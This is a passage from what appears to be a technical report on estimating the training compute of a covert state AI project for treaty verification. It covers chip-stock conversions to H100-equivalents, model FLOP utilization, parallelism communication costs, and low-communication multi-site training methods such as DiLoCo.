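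### A stock of 90,000 chips

Suppose that after deductions for missing parts, faults and power, a state has 20,000 H100s, 40,000 A100s and 30,000 Ascend 910Cs. The table converts them into H100e at 16 bits and at FP8, using Rahman's 600 TFLOPS for the 910C. The A100 and the 910C have no FP8 arithmetic, so the FP8 conversion uses their 16-bit speeds.

| Chip | Number | H100e per chip, 16-bit | Total H100e, 16-bit | H100e per chip, FP8 | Total H100e, FP8 |
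|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| A100 | 40,000 | 0.32 | 12,600 | 0.16 | 6,300 |
| Ascend 910C | 30,000 | 0.61 | 18,200 | 0.30 | 9,100 |
| All | 90,000 | | 51,000 | | 35,000 |

The stock's combined peak at 16 bits is 5.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Counting it as 90,000 H100s would overstate its speed by about 77%. In 100 days at 40% of peak, with no other losses, the stock would deliver 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is well above the bans at 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP but below those at 10^27.

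At FP8, the total falls by 30% to 35,000 H100e, although no chip is slower. The H100s do twice as many operations per second, which raises the combined peak to 7.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s. But the H100 is also the unit of measurement, so each of the other 70,000 chips counts for half as many H100e. Multiplying 35,000 H100e by the H100's 16-bit speed would give half the correct peak.

Both the A100 and the 910C can do 8-bit arithmetic in INT8. Huawei's *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) argues that INT8 can be about as efficient as FP8 hardware, but the paper is about inference. If a project trained in INT8 at twice the 16-bit speed, the stock would again equal about 51,000 H100e, measured at the 8-bit rate. This is unlikely because training large models in INT8 is much less established than training them in FP8.

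With Huawei's own figure for the 910C, 781 TFLOPS, the totals are 56,000 H100e at 16 bits and 38,000 at FP8. The higher figure has better support, and a verifier looking for an upper bound should use it. Later examples keep the 51,000 because the 10% difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the number of chips.

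## Utilization and interconnect limits within one site

Chips in training deliver only a fraction of their peak throughput. That fraction, measured while a run is making progress, is the factor u, or model FLOP utilization (MFU). The calculations so far have mostly used 40%. Large runs have achieved about 18% to 43%, depending on the type of model, the links between the chips and the skill of the engineers, so u alone can change an estimate by more than a factor of two.

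### What MFU counts

MFU compares the arithmetic that training requires with the arithmetic that the chips could do in the same time:

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak throughput of one chip)

The rule of six estimates training compute as 6 FLOP per parameter per token, counting only the active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on language models for Portuguese, describes a test in which 256 A100s trained a 7-billion-parameter model at 774,000 tokens per second. By this rule the training needs 3.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and the chips' combined peak is 8.0 × 10^16, so the MFU is 41%. The report gives 144 TFLOPS per chip, or 46% of peak, probably because it counts some operations that the rule leaves out.

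Hardware utilization counts every operation the chips execute, including repeated work. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs later. If memory is short, the training program can discard them and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass increases the computation from six operations per parameter and token to eight, so a run with a hardware utilization of 40% would have an MFU of 30%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which recomputing every block of the model freed nearly two thirds of the memory used by activations and reduced training speed by about a fifth.

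Standard chip monitors report a different measure, "GPU utilization", which *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) describes as the percentage of time during which at least one program is active on the chip, however little of the chip it uses. In one set of readings in *AIMeter* (2025), a paper on a monitoring tool, GPU utilization was 64%, while the figure for the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, was 20%. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), a chip that is waiting for its own memory can look fully busy while its MFU falls, and its power draw is not expected to follow MFU either. A site's electricity consumption is therefore weak evidence of how much training it does.

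Even a published MFU can be wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) compared the MFU that training software reported with readings from counters on the chips. One job on 288 chips had a reported MFU of 54%, seemingly one of the best in the company, but the corrected figure was 18%. The software had assumed that the model's experts worked on vectors of 2,048 numbers, although the model first compressed these to 512.

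### How chips divide the work

Most of the losses come from dividing one model among thousands of chips. In each training step, the chips process a batch of tokens, calculate a gradient (how each parameter should change) and update the parameters. Engineers combine up to four methods of dividing this work, and each needs a different amount of traffic between chips.

In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups combine their gradients once per step, so the traffic depends on the size of the model, not the number of tokens. A variant called fully sharded data parallelism spreads the parameters over the chips and collects each layer's parameters just before use. This saves memory but needs more traffic.

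Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. Each chip then has only part of a result, so the chips must add their parts together in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of layers. Each group sends its activations to the next, and gradients travel back in the reverse order.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which a small component called a router picks a few separate subnetworks, called experts, for each token. It puts the experts on different chips, so each token's data must travel to the chosen experts and back in every mixture-of-experts layer. The traffic grows with the number of experts chosen per token.

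*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) derives formulas for the traffic between chips in a simplified model of training. The example here is a dense model with 96 layers and 206 billion parameters, trained on 8,192 H100s with a batch of 4,096 texts of 4,096 tokens each. The chips hold 128 copies of the model. Each copy has eight pipeline stages, and each stage splits its matrices among eight chips. An H100 can receive about 450 GB/s from chips in the same server over Nvidia's NVLink, and about 50 GB/s from other servers over a fast network. The table shows how much data each chip receives per step at two bytes per number, and how long that takes over each type of link.

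| Method | Division | Data received per chip | Time over NVLink | Time over the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 8 chips | 180 GB | 0.4 s | 3.6 s |
| Data parallelism | 128 copies | 13 GB | 0.03 s | 0.3 s |
| Pipeline parallelism | 8 stages | 0.9 GB | 0.002 s | 0.02 s |

The arithmetic for one step takes 2.6 seconds at peak speed, and the whole step takes 6.4 seconds at an MFU of 40%. Tensor parallelism is practical inside a server, but its communication would take more than half of that time over the network. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) therefore recommends keeping tensor and expert traffic within the group of chips that NVLink connects, and using pipeline parallelism to spread a model over more servers.

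### Where the rest of the peak goes

Some of the loss occurs inside a single chip, partly because its clock speed drops under heavy load. Pedersen and colleagues ran one large matrix multiplication continuously on an H100 and recorded an average of 1,352 MHz, while the published peak assumes 1,830 MHz. At the lower speed, the chip could reach at most 74% of peak. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training with cheaper chips, found almost the same limit for Nvidia's L40S, which reached 270 of its advertised 362 TFLOPS on a large multiplication.

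Chips also spend time on operations that do little arithmetic for each byte they read, such as normalizing activations or updating the weights. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of these operations, and the tensor cores sit idle while they run. In Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70% of the execution time for Llama 3 405B, a dense model, but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. If the tensor cores work 70% of the time at 74% of peak, the MFU is already down to about 52%. Dividing a model among more chips also makes the matrices smaller, and small matrices are inefficient because the chip uses each number it loads only a few times. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 working in 8 bits needs matrices of about 900 by 900 to keep its tensor cores busy.

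Chips also lose time waiting for the network. Engineers try to reduce the wait by sending data while the chips calculate something else, but communication and calculation compete for the same hardware. Tao and colleagues found that overlapping them can slow the calculation by more than the waiting time it saves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem at Reflection, the model's developer. One normalization routine took up so much of each chip that communication stalled, and replacing it shortened every training step by 10%.

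In a pipeline, the last stage has nothing to do until the first piece of work has passed through all the others, and the first stage has to wait at the end of the forward pass until gradients come back. To shorten the wait, engineers cut the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. With p stages and m microbatches, the share of time each stage is idle is

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

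In the example, each copy of the model gets 32 texts per step. If each text is a microbatch, the eight stages are idle for 7/39, or 18%, of the time. If all 32 texts went through together, the stages would be idle for 7/8, or 88%, of the time. Engineers can reduce the idle time further by giving each stage several groups of layers, so that every microbatch passes through the pipeline several times. With four groups per stage, the idle share falls to 7/135, or about 5%. Pipeline traffic grows more than fourfold, from 0.9 to 4.2 GB per chip, but is still small. With p stages, newer schedules eliminate almost all idle time if there are at least 2p − 1 microbatches and enough memory.

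In mixture-of-experts models, chips also wait because the router may send many tokens to one expert and few to another, and the layer is finished only when the busiest chip is. If that chip has 30% more tokens than average, this part of the step takes 30% longer than it would with an even split. Nvidia's benchmarks and those of Tao and colleagues avoided most of this loss by forcing or approximating an even split, so real training with the same software would probably be slower.

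A simple mistake can lower utilization more than any of these. Pedersen and colleagues describe a job on 256 H100s in which someone had left a debugging option on, so the chips checked every data exchange through the much slower host processors. Turning it off raised utilization by a factor of 2.5.

### Chips without fast links or switches

A hidden stock may have good chips but a poor network, especially if it consists of many small purchases. In the example above, suppose the 8,192 chips had no NVLink and all traffic went over the 50 GB/s network. If none of the traffic overlapped with arithmetic, each step would take 9.6 seconds instead of 6.4, and the MFU would fall from 40% to about 27%. With ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet (12.5 GB/s per chip), the MFU would fall to about 12%.

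The operators could instead divide the work differently. Without tensor parallelism, they might use 32 pipeline stages and 256 copies of the model. Each copy would get only 16 microbatches, and with the simple schedule the stages would be idle for 31/47, or 66%, of the time. A schedule without idle time needs at least 63 microbatches, which would make the batch about four times as large. Beyond some batch size, extra tokens barely improve the gradient. A smaller model would be easier to divide, so a poor network also affects which model a project can sensibly train.

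Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to slow links between servers. Nvidia's engineers spread DeepSeek-V3's experts over 64 chips. With H100s, this took eight servers, and traffic between the experts would have taken nearly half of each training step with standard software. The engineers reduced the loss by using a special communication library and overlapping traffic with computation. The overlap required extra memory, which they freed by training in FP8. Nvidia connects GB200s by NVLink in racks of 72, so with those chips all 64 shared fast links and the problem largely disappeared. The host processors then became the bottleneck because they could not issue instructions fast enough.

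Good engineering can compensate for moderately slower links between chips. DeepSeek got 344 TFLOPS per chip when it trained V3 on H800s, which have slower links than H100s. Nvidia's software processed 1,412 tokens per second on each H100 with the same model, which comes to only 313 TFLOPS by the rule of six. Fast links also don't guarantee high utilization. Reflection trained Beam in 72-chip racks and reached an MFU of only 21%.

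The arrangement of chips within a site also matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that assigning a job to random servers in a cluster can slow training on 512 chips by a factor of two to three, because the traffic congests the switches. An operator who fills a site with whatever hardware arrives may also have to mix chip types. If the stock of 90,000 chips from the previous section trained one model and every chip got the same amount of work, all would run at the pace of the A100s. The stock would lose 44% of its combined peak before any other loss. Giving faster chips more work would recover part of this but complicate the software.

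### Utilization in recent runs

The table lists MFU for large runs and benchmarks, measured against the dense 16-bit peak even where training used FP8. The values for the Nvidia benchmarks are calculated from the published tokens per second using the rule of six.

| Model or group of jobs | Chips | MFU | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% | Dense model, 16-bit |
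| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800 | 35% | Mixture of experts, FP8 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | about 6,000 Ascend | 30% | Mixture of experts |
| DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia benchmark (2026) | 1,024 H100 | 32% | FP8, forced even routing |
| Qwen3-235B, Nvidia benchmark (2026) | 256 H100 | 28% | 16-bit, forced even routing |
| Olmo-core test, 296 billion parameters (2026) | 512 B300 | 34% | 16-bit, random routing |
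| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300 | 21% | Mixture of experts, 16-bit, steady state |
| 608 training jobs at Nvidia (2025) | 8 to 5,888 H100 | 25% on average | Mostly research jobs |

The highest MFU values come from a dense model, and the newer runs are no better than the older ones. Developers have moved to mixture-of-experts models, which do less arithmetic per token but must still store and update all their parameters. A lower MFU can be worth accepting because such a model may need fewer operations to reach the same quality. This complicates comparison with a treaty limit in FLOP, since a well-designed mixture-of-experts model can be more capable than a dense model trained with the same compute.

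Nvidia publishes higher figures for its own benchmarks. It reports 368 TFLOPS per H100 on DeepSeek-V3, or 37% of the 16-bit peak, because it counts more operations than the rule of six does. An analyst who combines Nvidia's 37% with a compute total from the rule of six would overestimate how many tokens the chips can train on by about 17%.

These benchmarks also narrow the previous section's estimate that FP8 speeds up training by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6. On GB200s, switching from 16-bit to FP8 raised throughput by 22% for both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. Pedersen and colleagues observed a smaller gain during a month of training on 6,144 GB200s. Engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of FP4, FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic to 16-bit alone, and throughput stayed roughly the same. A factor of 1.2 is therefore a reasonable central value.

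Ordinary jobs have lower utilization than published flagship runs. When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed several large Nvidia clusters, training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, compared with the 35% to 50% they consider healthy. In their sample of 608 jobs, those on 1,024 chips averaged 35%, while nine jobs on 5,888 chips averaged 14%. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the jobs trained different models and those on 1,536 chips did even worse than the largest. MFU can also be low when training small models. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a report on Turkish legal models, gives median values of 19% to 21% on H100s for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

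The evidence for Huawei's chips is thinner. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei reported an MFU of 30.0% for a model with 718 billion parameters, after optimizations that raised MFU by 58.7%. MFU must therefore have started at about 19%, which may be closer to what a less experienced team would get. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), from China Telecom and Huawei, describes models with 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters trained entirely on Ascend chips, with near-linear scaling over thousands of devices. Near-linear scaling means that utilization hardly falls as a cluster grows, but it does not show that utilization was high at the start. The same limitation applies to *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), which reports about 90% scaling efficiency on Intel chips when a run grew from 384 to 12,288 units, each a part of one processor.

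The peak throughput used to calculate MFU is also uncertain for Ascend chips. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training with Huawei's large systems, uses a peak of about 353 TFLOPS per chip. If that figure is for one of the two dies in an Ascend 910C, the whole accelerator has about 706 TFLOPS, between the 600 and 781 that other sources give. Applying the same 30% MFU to a peak of 781 TFLOPS instead of 600 raises the estimated compute by about 30% for the same training run.

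Over a longer period, utilization has changed little compared with other factors. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* finds that the MFU of large runs varied by less than a factor of two over six years, and argues that most optimization only offset the added communication in larger clusters. Epoch AI leaves utilization out of its breakdown of the growth in training compute, partly because the trend is small. Analysts can therefore use older runs to estimate a secret project's utilization, and have little reason to expect it to be much higher.

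### Inferring utilization from chip-hours

Many developers publish the size of a run and the chip-hours it took but not the MFU. An outsider can then calculate the share of peak that the chips delivered:

Realized share = total FLOP / (chip-hours × 3,600 × peak throughput)

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. With 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the rule of six, this is

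(3.8 × 10^25) / (30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 35%

The same calculation gave the 35% for DeepSeek-V3 in the previous section. The two results agree so well partly by coincidence, because the inputs measure different things. Meta's hours probably include interruptions and perhaps some work besides the main training. DeepSeek's total chip-hours are exactly 180,000 per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total may be a normal training rate scaled up to the whole run, which would leave out time lost to failures. Using the more detailed count for Meta's model, 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, would raise Meta's result to 37%.

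Beam shows how far apart the realized share and the MFU can be. Reflection trained the model, which has 23.4 billion active parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens. This required 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3. The run occupied 6,144 chips for 20.2 days, or 2.98 million chip-hours, excluding 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. At a peak of 2,250 TFLOPS per chip, the realized share is 14%.

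The report on Beam gives an MFU of 21% in steady operation. After each restart the chips took about half an hour to get back to 90% of their normal speed, which lowered the average to 18%. Only 77% of the run's time produced lasting progress, so the realized share was 14% (18% × 77%). In the formula for C, the 18% belongs in u and the 77% in a, the separate factor for time lost to crashes and repeated work. If an analyst uses a realized share from chip-hours as u and then deducts downtime again, the estimate will be too low, by 23% in Beam's case.

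### How large a single cluster can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also calculated how large a training run can become before data movement limits it, even with good engineering. They assumed that a run lasts three months, so a larger run needs more chips. Each chip then gets a smaller piece of every matrix but has to communicate more. Larger batches would give the chips more work, but they help only until extra tokens stop improving the gradient.

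For dense models on H100s in ordinary eight-chip servers, they found that utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once a training run exceeds about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The limit is 3 × 10^28 FLOP for A100s and 3 × 10^27 for V100s, an older generation with slower links. Sparse models have a higher limit on H100s, at 7 × 10^28 FLOP.

A harder limit comes from latency, the minimum delay of each operation, which no number of extra chips can reduce. The calculation has few steps:

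- In their model, a network with 100 layers needs at least 400 matrix multiplications one after another in each training step. At 9 microseconds each, including communication, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
- Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the model can process at most 8.6 × 10^15 tokens.
- At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for the efficient use of compute, the largest model has 4.3 × 10^14 parameters.
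- Six times parameters times tokens gives about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Both limits are rough because they depend on the square of the ratio between batch size and number of layers, and nobody knows how large useful batches can become for much larger models. Under the most favorable assumption about batches, the first limit rises from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. But the calculation ignores chip failures and assumes that all experts get equal work, so real clusters should reach the limits in smaller training runs.

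These limits hardly matter for a well-connected hidden cluster. Reaching 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak would take about 6.5 million H100s, more than four times the AI Futures Project's median estimate for a hidden Chinese stock. That much compute is also 20 times the highest proposed ban threshold. Poor utilization in a smaller cluster is more likely to come from the software, the network or the model design than from a fundamental limit.

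Slower links reduce the limit. In the simplified version of the calculation, it changes with the fourth power of the bandwidth between servers, if everything else stays the same. A quarter of the usual bandwidth would lower it from 2 × 10^28 to about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which about 26,000 H100s could reach in 90 days at 40% utilization. Larger clusters would still train faster, but less efficiently. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips once bandwidth is the bottleneck. A cluster 16 times as large would then have 40% to 50% of the smaller cluster's utilization and do six to eight times as much work.

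### Values for a covert operator

For pretraining at a single site, 30% is a reasonable central value for u, with a low value of 15% and a high value of 45%. These values are fractions of the dense 16-bit peak and exclude time lost to crashes. They are judgments based on a few runs, most of them by developers who had reason to publish good results.

The central value fits the best evidence on the kind of model and hardware that a state might use. Huawei reached 30% on Ascend chips. DeepSeek reached 35% on H800s using FP8, which corresponds to about 29% at 16 bits if FP8 made training 1.2 times as fast. Chinese laboratories clearly have the necessary skills, but a secret project could probably use only some of their skilled staff, might get no help from the manufacturer, and would have fewer chances to test its software on large clusters beforehand. These are reasons to keep the central value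 below the 38% to 43% that Meta achieved with a dense model on a uniform cluster.

The low value would fit a project with mixed chips, weak links between servers or an inexperienced team. Beam averaged 18% on excellent hardware, Huawei's engineers started from about 19%, and some groups of large jobs at Nvidia averaged 12% to 17%. Utilization could be even lower if the chips had neither NVLink nor a fast network, but the operators would then have good reason to train a smaller model or replace the network before a long run.

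The high value is slightly above the best result in the table. It suits a verifier who wants an upper bound and has to assume a dense model, complete servers and expert staff. If the project might train in FP8 on chips that support it, the verifier can multiply the high value by 1.2, which gives 54% of the 16-bit peak. It would be wrong to multiply a value taken directly from DeepSeek's run, because it already includes the benefit of FP8. Utilization is usually different in reinforcement learning, since the chips spend much of their time generating text.

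For the mixed stock of 51,000 H100e, 100 days of training with no other losses would produce 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the low value of u, 1.3 × 10^26 at the central value and 2.0 × 10^26 at the high value. All three totals lie between the same proposed bans as the earlier estimate at 40%, so a better estimate of u would not change the conclusion about that stock. It would matter for a much smaller stock, because reaching 10^25 FLOP in 100 days takes about 2,600 H100s at 45% utilization but 7,800 at 15%. For a suspected site between those sizes, evidence about its servers and network could determine whether the analyst considers a violation possible.

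## How training across separate sites works

The estimates so far are for chips that are all in one place. A state may instead spread its hidden chips across several sites, for example because no single site has enough power. Whether the sites can train one model together depends mainly on how much data they must exchange and how fast the links between them are.

### The bandwidth problem

The simplest arrangement is data parallelism with a full copy of the model at each site. The sites must then combine their gradients before any of them can start the next step. A gradient has one number per parameter, so for a model with 100 billion parameters in a 16-bit format it comes to

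(100 × 10^9) × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10^12 bits, or 200 GB

Two sites can send each other their gradients. With more sites, the usual method is a ring all-reduce. Pieces of the gradient travel around a ring of sites, each site adds its own values, and the finished sums then travel around again. With n sites, each one sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradient. For a 200 GB gradient, that is 200 GB per step with two sites, 350 GB with eight, and never more than 400 GB.

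Suppose 3,200 H100s, divided equally between two sites, train this model on 2 trillion tokens. The run takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. With 16 million tokens per batch, the run has 125,000 steps. At 30% utilization, each step takes about 10 seconds, so the computation alone would take about two weeks. The table shows how much time the exchanges would add if the chips had to wait for them.

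| Link between the sites | One exchange | All 125,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbps | 4.4 hours | 63 years |
| 10 Gbps | 160 seconds | 230 days |
| 1 Tbps | 1.6 seconds | 2.3 days |

In a more extreme example from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way with 32-bit gradients would take about 5,000 years at 60 Mbps, a typical consumer upload speed. A project can avoid such delays by building much faster links or exchanging much less data.

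### Synchronous training over dedicated fibre

If the links between sites are fast enough, the sites can keep exchanging gradients at every step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a design that would do this across data centers placed next to 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre would connect the sites. Together, the data centers would draw 10 GW and run about 3.7 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. In 100 days at 30% utilization, the chips could do 5 × 10^28 FLOP of training in FP8, which is 50 times the highest proposed ban threshold.

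The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token. Epoch AI estimates that batches of about 1.1 billion tokens would still be useful for such a model, so each step could take 4.8 seconds. The aim is to add no more than 5% to this, or about a quarter of a second. Two delays count towards that limit:

- Light in fibre needs about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km.
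- The gradient comes to about 1.15 × 10^15 bits. Over links of 6 petabits per second (6 × 10^15 bits per second), sending it takes about 190 milliseconds.

Each exchange would therefore take about 220 milliseconds. Even if no exchange overlapped with calculation, the run would take at most five days longer than in a single cluster. The links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but they would be cheap compared with the rest of the project. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million and that building the data centers would cost about $90 billion, excluding the chips.

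The two sites in the smaller example would need far less. To keep each exchange to 5% of a 10-second step, they would have to send 200 GB in half a second, which takes 3.2 Tbps. One pair of fibres in Epoch AI's design carries 51 Tbps. Distance also hardly matters, because 1,000 km of fibre adds only 5 milliseconds each way.

Synchronous training gives essentially the same result as training in one cluster with the same batches, because the sites combine their full gradients at every step. The main drawback is that chips spend time waiting, which lowers utilization.

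Epoch AI's 10 GW network is hypothetical, but developers already use the same approach on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model with two data centers 1,000 km apart. According to SemiAnalysis, Google was upgrading a group of sites in Iowa and Nebraska with fast fibre. Some of these sites are about 15 miles apart, and one is about 50 miles away. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers.

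Distance alone therefore does not necessarily prevent a state from combining its sites. However, Epoch AI considers large data centers connected by dedicated fibre easy to track, which is a drawback for a secret project.

### How DiLoCo works

In low-communication training, each site works alone for many steps between exchanges. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, from *DiLoCo* by Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind. It uses two optimizers, which are rules for turning gradients into changes to the parameters. One round has six steps:

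1. All sites start with the same parameters, θ, and each has its own part of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps without contacting the others. These inner steps use AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from θ. The result is a pseudo-gradient, so called because the method treats it like a gradient, although it sums up H steps of training.
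4. The sites exchange their pseudo-gradients and calculate the average, Δ.
5. An outer optimizer uses Δ to update θ. It has momentum, which means that it also adds part of the changes from earlier rounds.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the updated θ, and the next round begins.

The outer optimizer is a standard one called Nesterov momentum. With the settings that Douillard and colleagues chose, a learning rate of 0.7 and a momentum of 0.9, the update is

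v ← 0.9 × v + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × v)

where v starts at zero and accumulates the changes from round to round. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and after H steps it is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so Δ is 0.08. Simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. The outer optimizer sets it to about 0.894, which is further than either site went alone. If the next round has the same average difference, the parameter falls by another 0.152, because momentum builds up when successive rounds agree. In the 2023 experiments, this worked much better than simple averaging.

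With H = 1 and plain gradient descent at both levels, DiLoCo is the same as ordinary data parallelism. A larger H saves bandwidth but gives the copies more time to drift apart. When Douillard and colleagues increased H from 50 to 1,000, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They chose 500 for their main experiments, which used up to 64 sites and models of up to 400 million parameters. *OpenDiLoCo*, an open-source version, has since trained a model across four countries on two continents. Training this way takes some extra compute, which the factor e accounts for.

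### How much bandwidth DiLoCo saves

The average bandwidth that each site needs in each direction is

bandwidth = 2(n − 1)/n × parameters × bits per parameter / (H × time per step)

The number of bits can be lower than 16 because the sites can round the pseudo-gradients before sending them. The table applies the formula to the two sites for a 100-billion-parameter model and 10-second steps.

| Steps between exchanges (H) | Bits per parameter | Data per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average bandwidth |
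|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 200 GB | 10 seconds | 160 Gbps |
| 100 | 16 | 200 GB | 17 minutes | 1.6 Gbps |
| 100 | 4 | 50 GB | 17 minutes | 400 Mbps |
| 500 | 16 | 200 GB | 83 minutes | 320 Mbps |
| 500 | 4 | 50 GB | 83 minutes | 80 Mbps |

The setup in the last row needs 2,000 times less bandwidth than ordinary training. Dividing the same chips among eight sites would raise the requirement to 140 Mbps per site, which an ordinary internet connection could still handle. But the row combines settings tested separately in two papers, so the 400 Mbps in the third row is better supported.

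These averages are enough only if the sites can send data while they train. In the original DiLoCo, they stop and wait for the exchange to finish. With H = 500 and 16-bit updates, each exchange would take 83 minutes over a 320 Mbps link, so the chips would be idle half the time. Keeping the wait to 5% of the training time would require 6.4 Gbps. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet with H = 100 and 8-bit updates. According to Epoch AI, the sites trained for about 38 minutes and then stopped for 7 minutes to exchange updates, or 16% of the total time.

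### Streaming DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo removes most of this waiting. It makes three changes to the original method (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*).

The first was to divide the model into fragments of three layers each and exchange them at different times. A model with 108 layers has 36 fragments. The sites still exchange each fragment once every 100 steps, but they send one fragment every two or three steps instead of the whole model at once. The total amount of data stays the same, but the largest single exchange is 36 times smaller.

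Sites also continue training while a fragment is in transit. When the combined update arrives, a site merges it with its own version of the fragment, which has changed in the meantime. The prediction error rose by less than 0.2% for delays of up to ten steps. Slow links are therefore more tolerable, because an exchange can last several training steps without stopping any chips.

The third change was a 4-bit format with one bit for the sign and three for the exponent. It can represent only powers of two, so it preserves only each number's sign and rough size. The sites use this format only to send updates, which they add up in 32 bits.

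Douillard and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth a 100-billion-parameter model would need for its chips to spend 95% of the time calculating. They assumed H = 100 and 4.9 seconds of calculation per step.

| Method | Bandwidth for 95% calculation time |
|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 391 Gbps |
| Original DiLoCo | 49 Gbps |
| With fragments | 11 Gbps |
| With fragments and overlap | 5.2 Gbps |
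| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit updates | 1.1 Gbps |

The formula gives an average of 0.8 Gbps for the last row, so the complete method comes close to the minimum for these settings. In a real test with a 1-billion-parameter model and 250 billion tokens, the sites exchanged 11 TB instead of 4,418 TB, and the model reached the same loss. This 400-fold reduction is expected, since the sites exchanged data 100 times less often and at a quarter of the size.

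Mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth for the same amount of training because the sites have to exchange all the parameters, not only the active ones. In DeepSeek-V3, about 5% of the parameters are active. In the simulation, that model needed about 4 Gbps to keep the chips almost fully busy, compared with 1 Tbps with an exchange at every step.

### How far updates can shrink

Updates can be rounded only so far before training suffers. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* by Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), 4-bit updates raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by 0.09% compared with 16-bit updates, while 2-bit updates raised it by 32% and 1-bit updates by 83%.

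Sites can instead send only part of the update, such as the largest changes. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, this worked clearly worse than sending all the values in 4 bits. Developers often add error feedback, in which each site stores the part it did not send and adds it to a later update, so small changes are delayed rather than lost. Epoch AI estimates that 4-bit rounding and partial updates together could have let INTELLECT-1's sites train a model eight times as large over the same links. It also warns that developers have not tested many of these methods at scale or in combination. An analyst should therefore assume 4 bits and H = 100 for a central estimate, and use stronger compression only for an upper bound.

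### Sites that do not wait for each other

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all sites to keep the same pace, so one slow or broken site can delay the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this requirement. Each site trains continuously and reports its step and token counts to a central program called the synchronizer, which needs no AI chips. At every step, the synchronizer collects one fragment from the sites that are ready, averages their versions of it, applies the outer update and sends the result back. The average gives more weight to sites that have processed more tokens and more tokens per step. A site that misses an exchange receives the next updates when it returns.

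The synchronizer can act as soon as one site has reported, but this makes poor use of the other sites' work. In an experiment with two generations of Google chips, Douillard and colleagues found that waiting for all eight groups used 84% of the chip-time. Acting on the first report raised this to 100%, but the average score on text benchmarks fell from 54.4 to 51.4. Waiting briefly after the first report, with the wait timed to fit within the training step, raised the score to 55.3 and kept all the chips busy.

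This could help a state with a mixed stock of chips, such as the stock of 90,000. If each site had only one type of chip, Decoupled DiLoCo could avoid much of the 44% loss that comes from holding faster chips to the A100s' pace. The evidence is limited because the slowest chips in the experiment were less than 30% slower than the fastest, whereas an H100's peak speed is more than three times an A100's.

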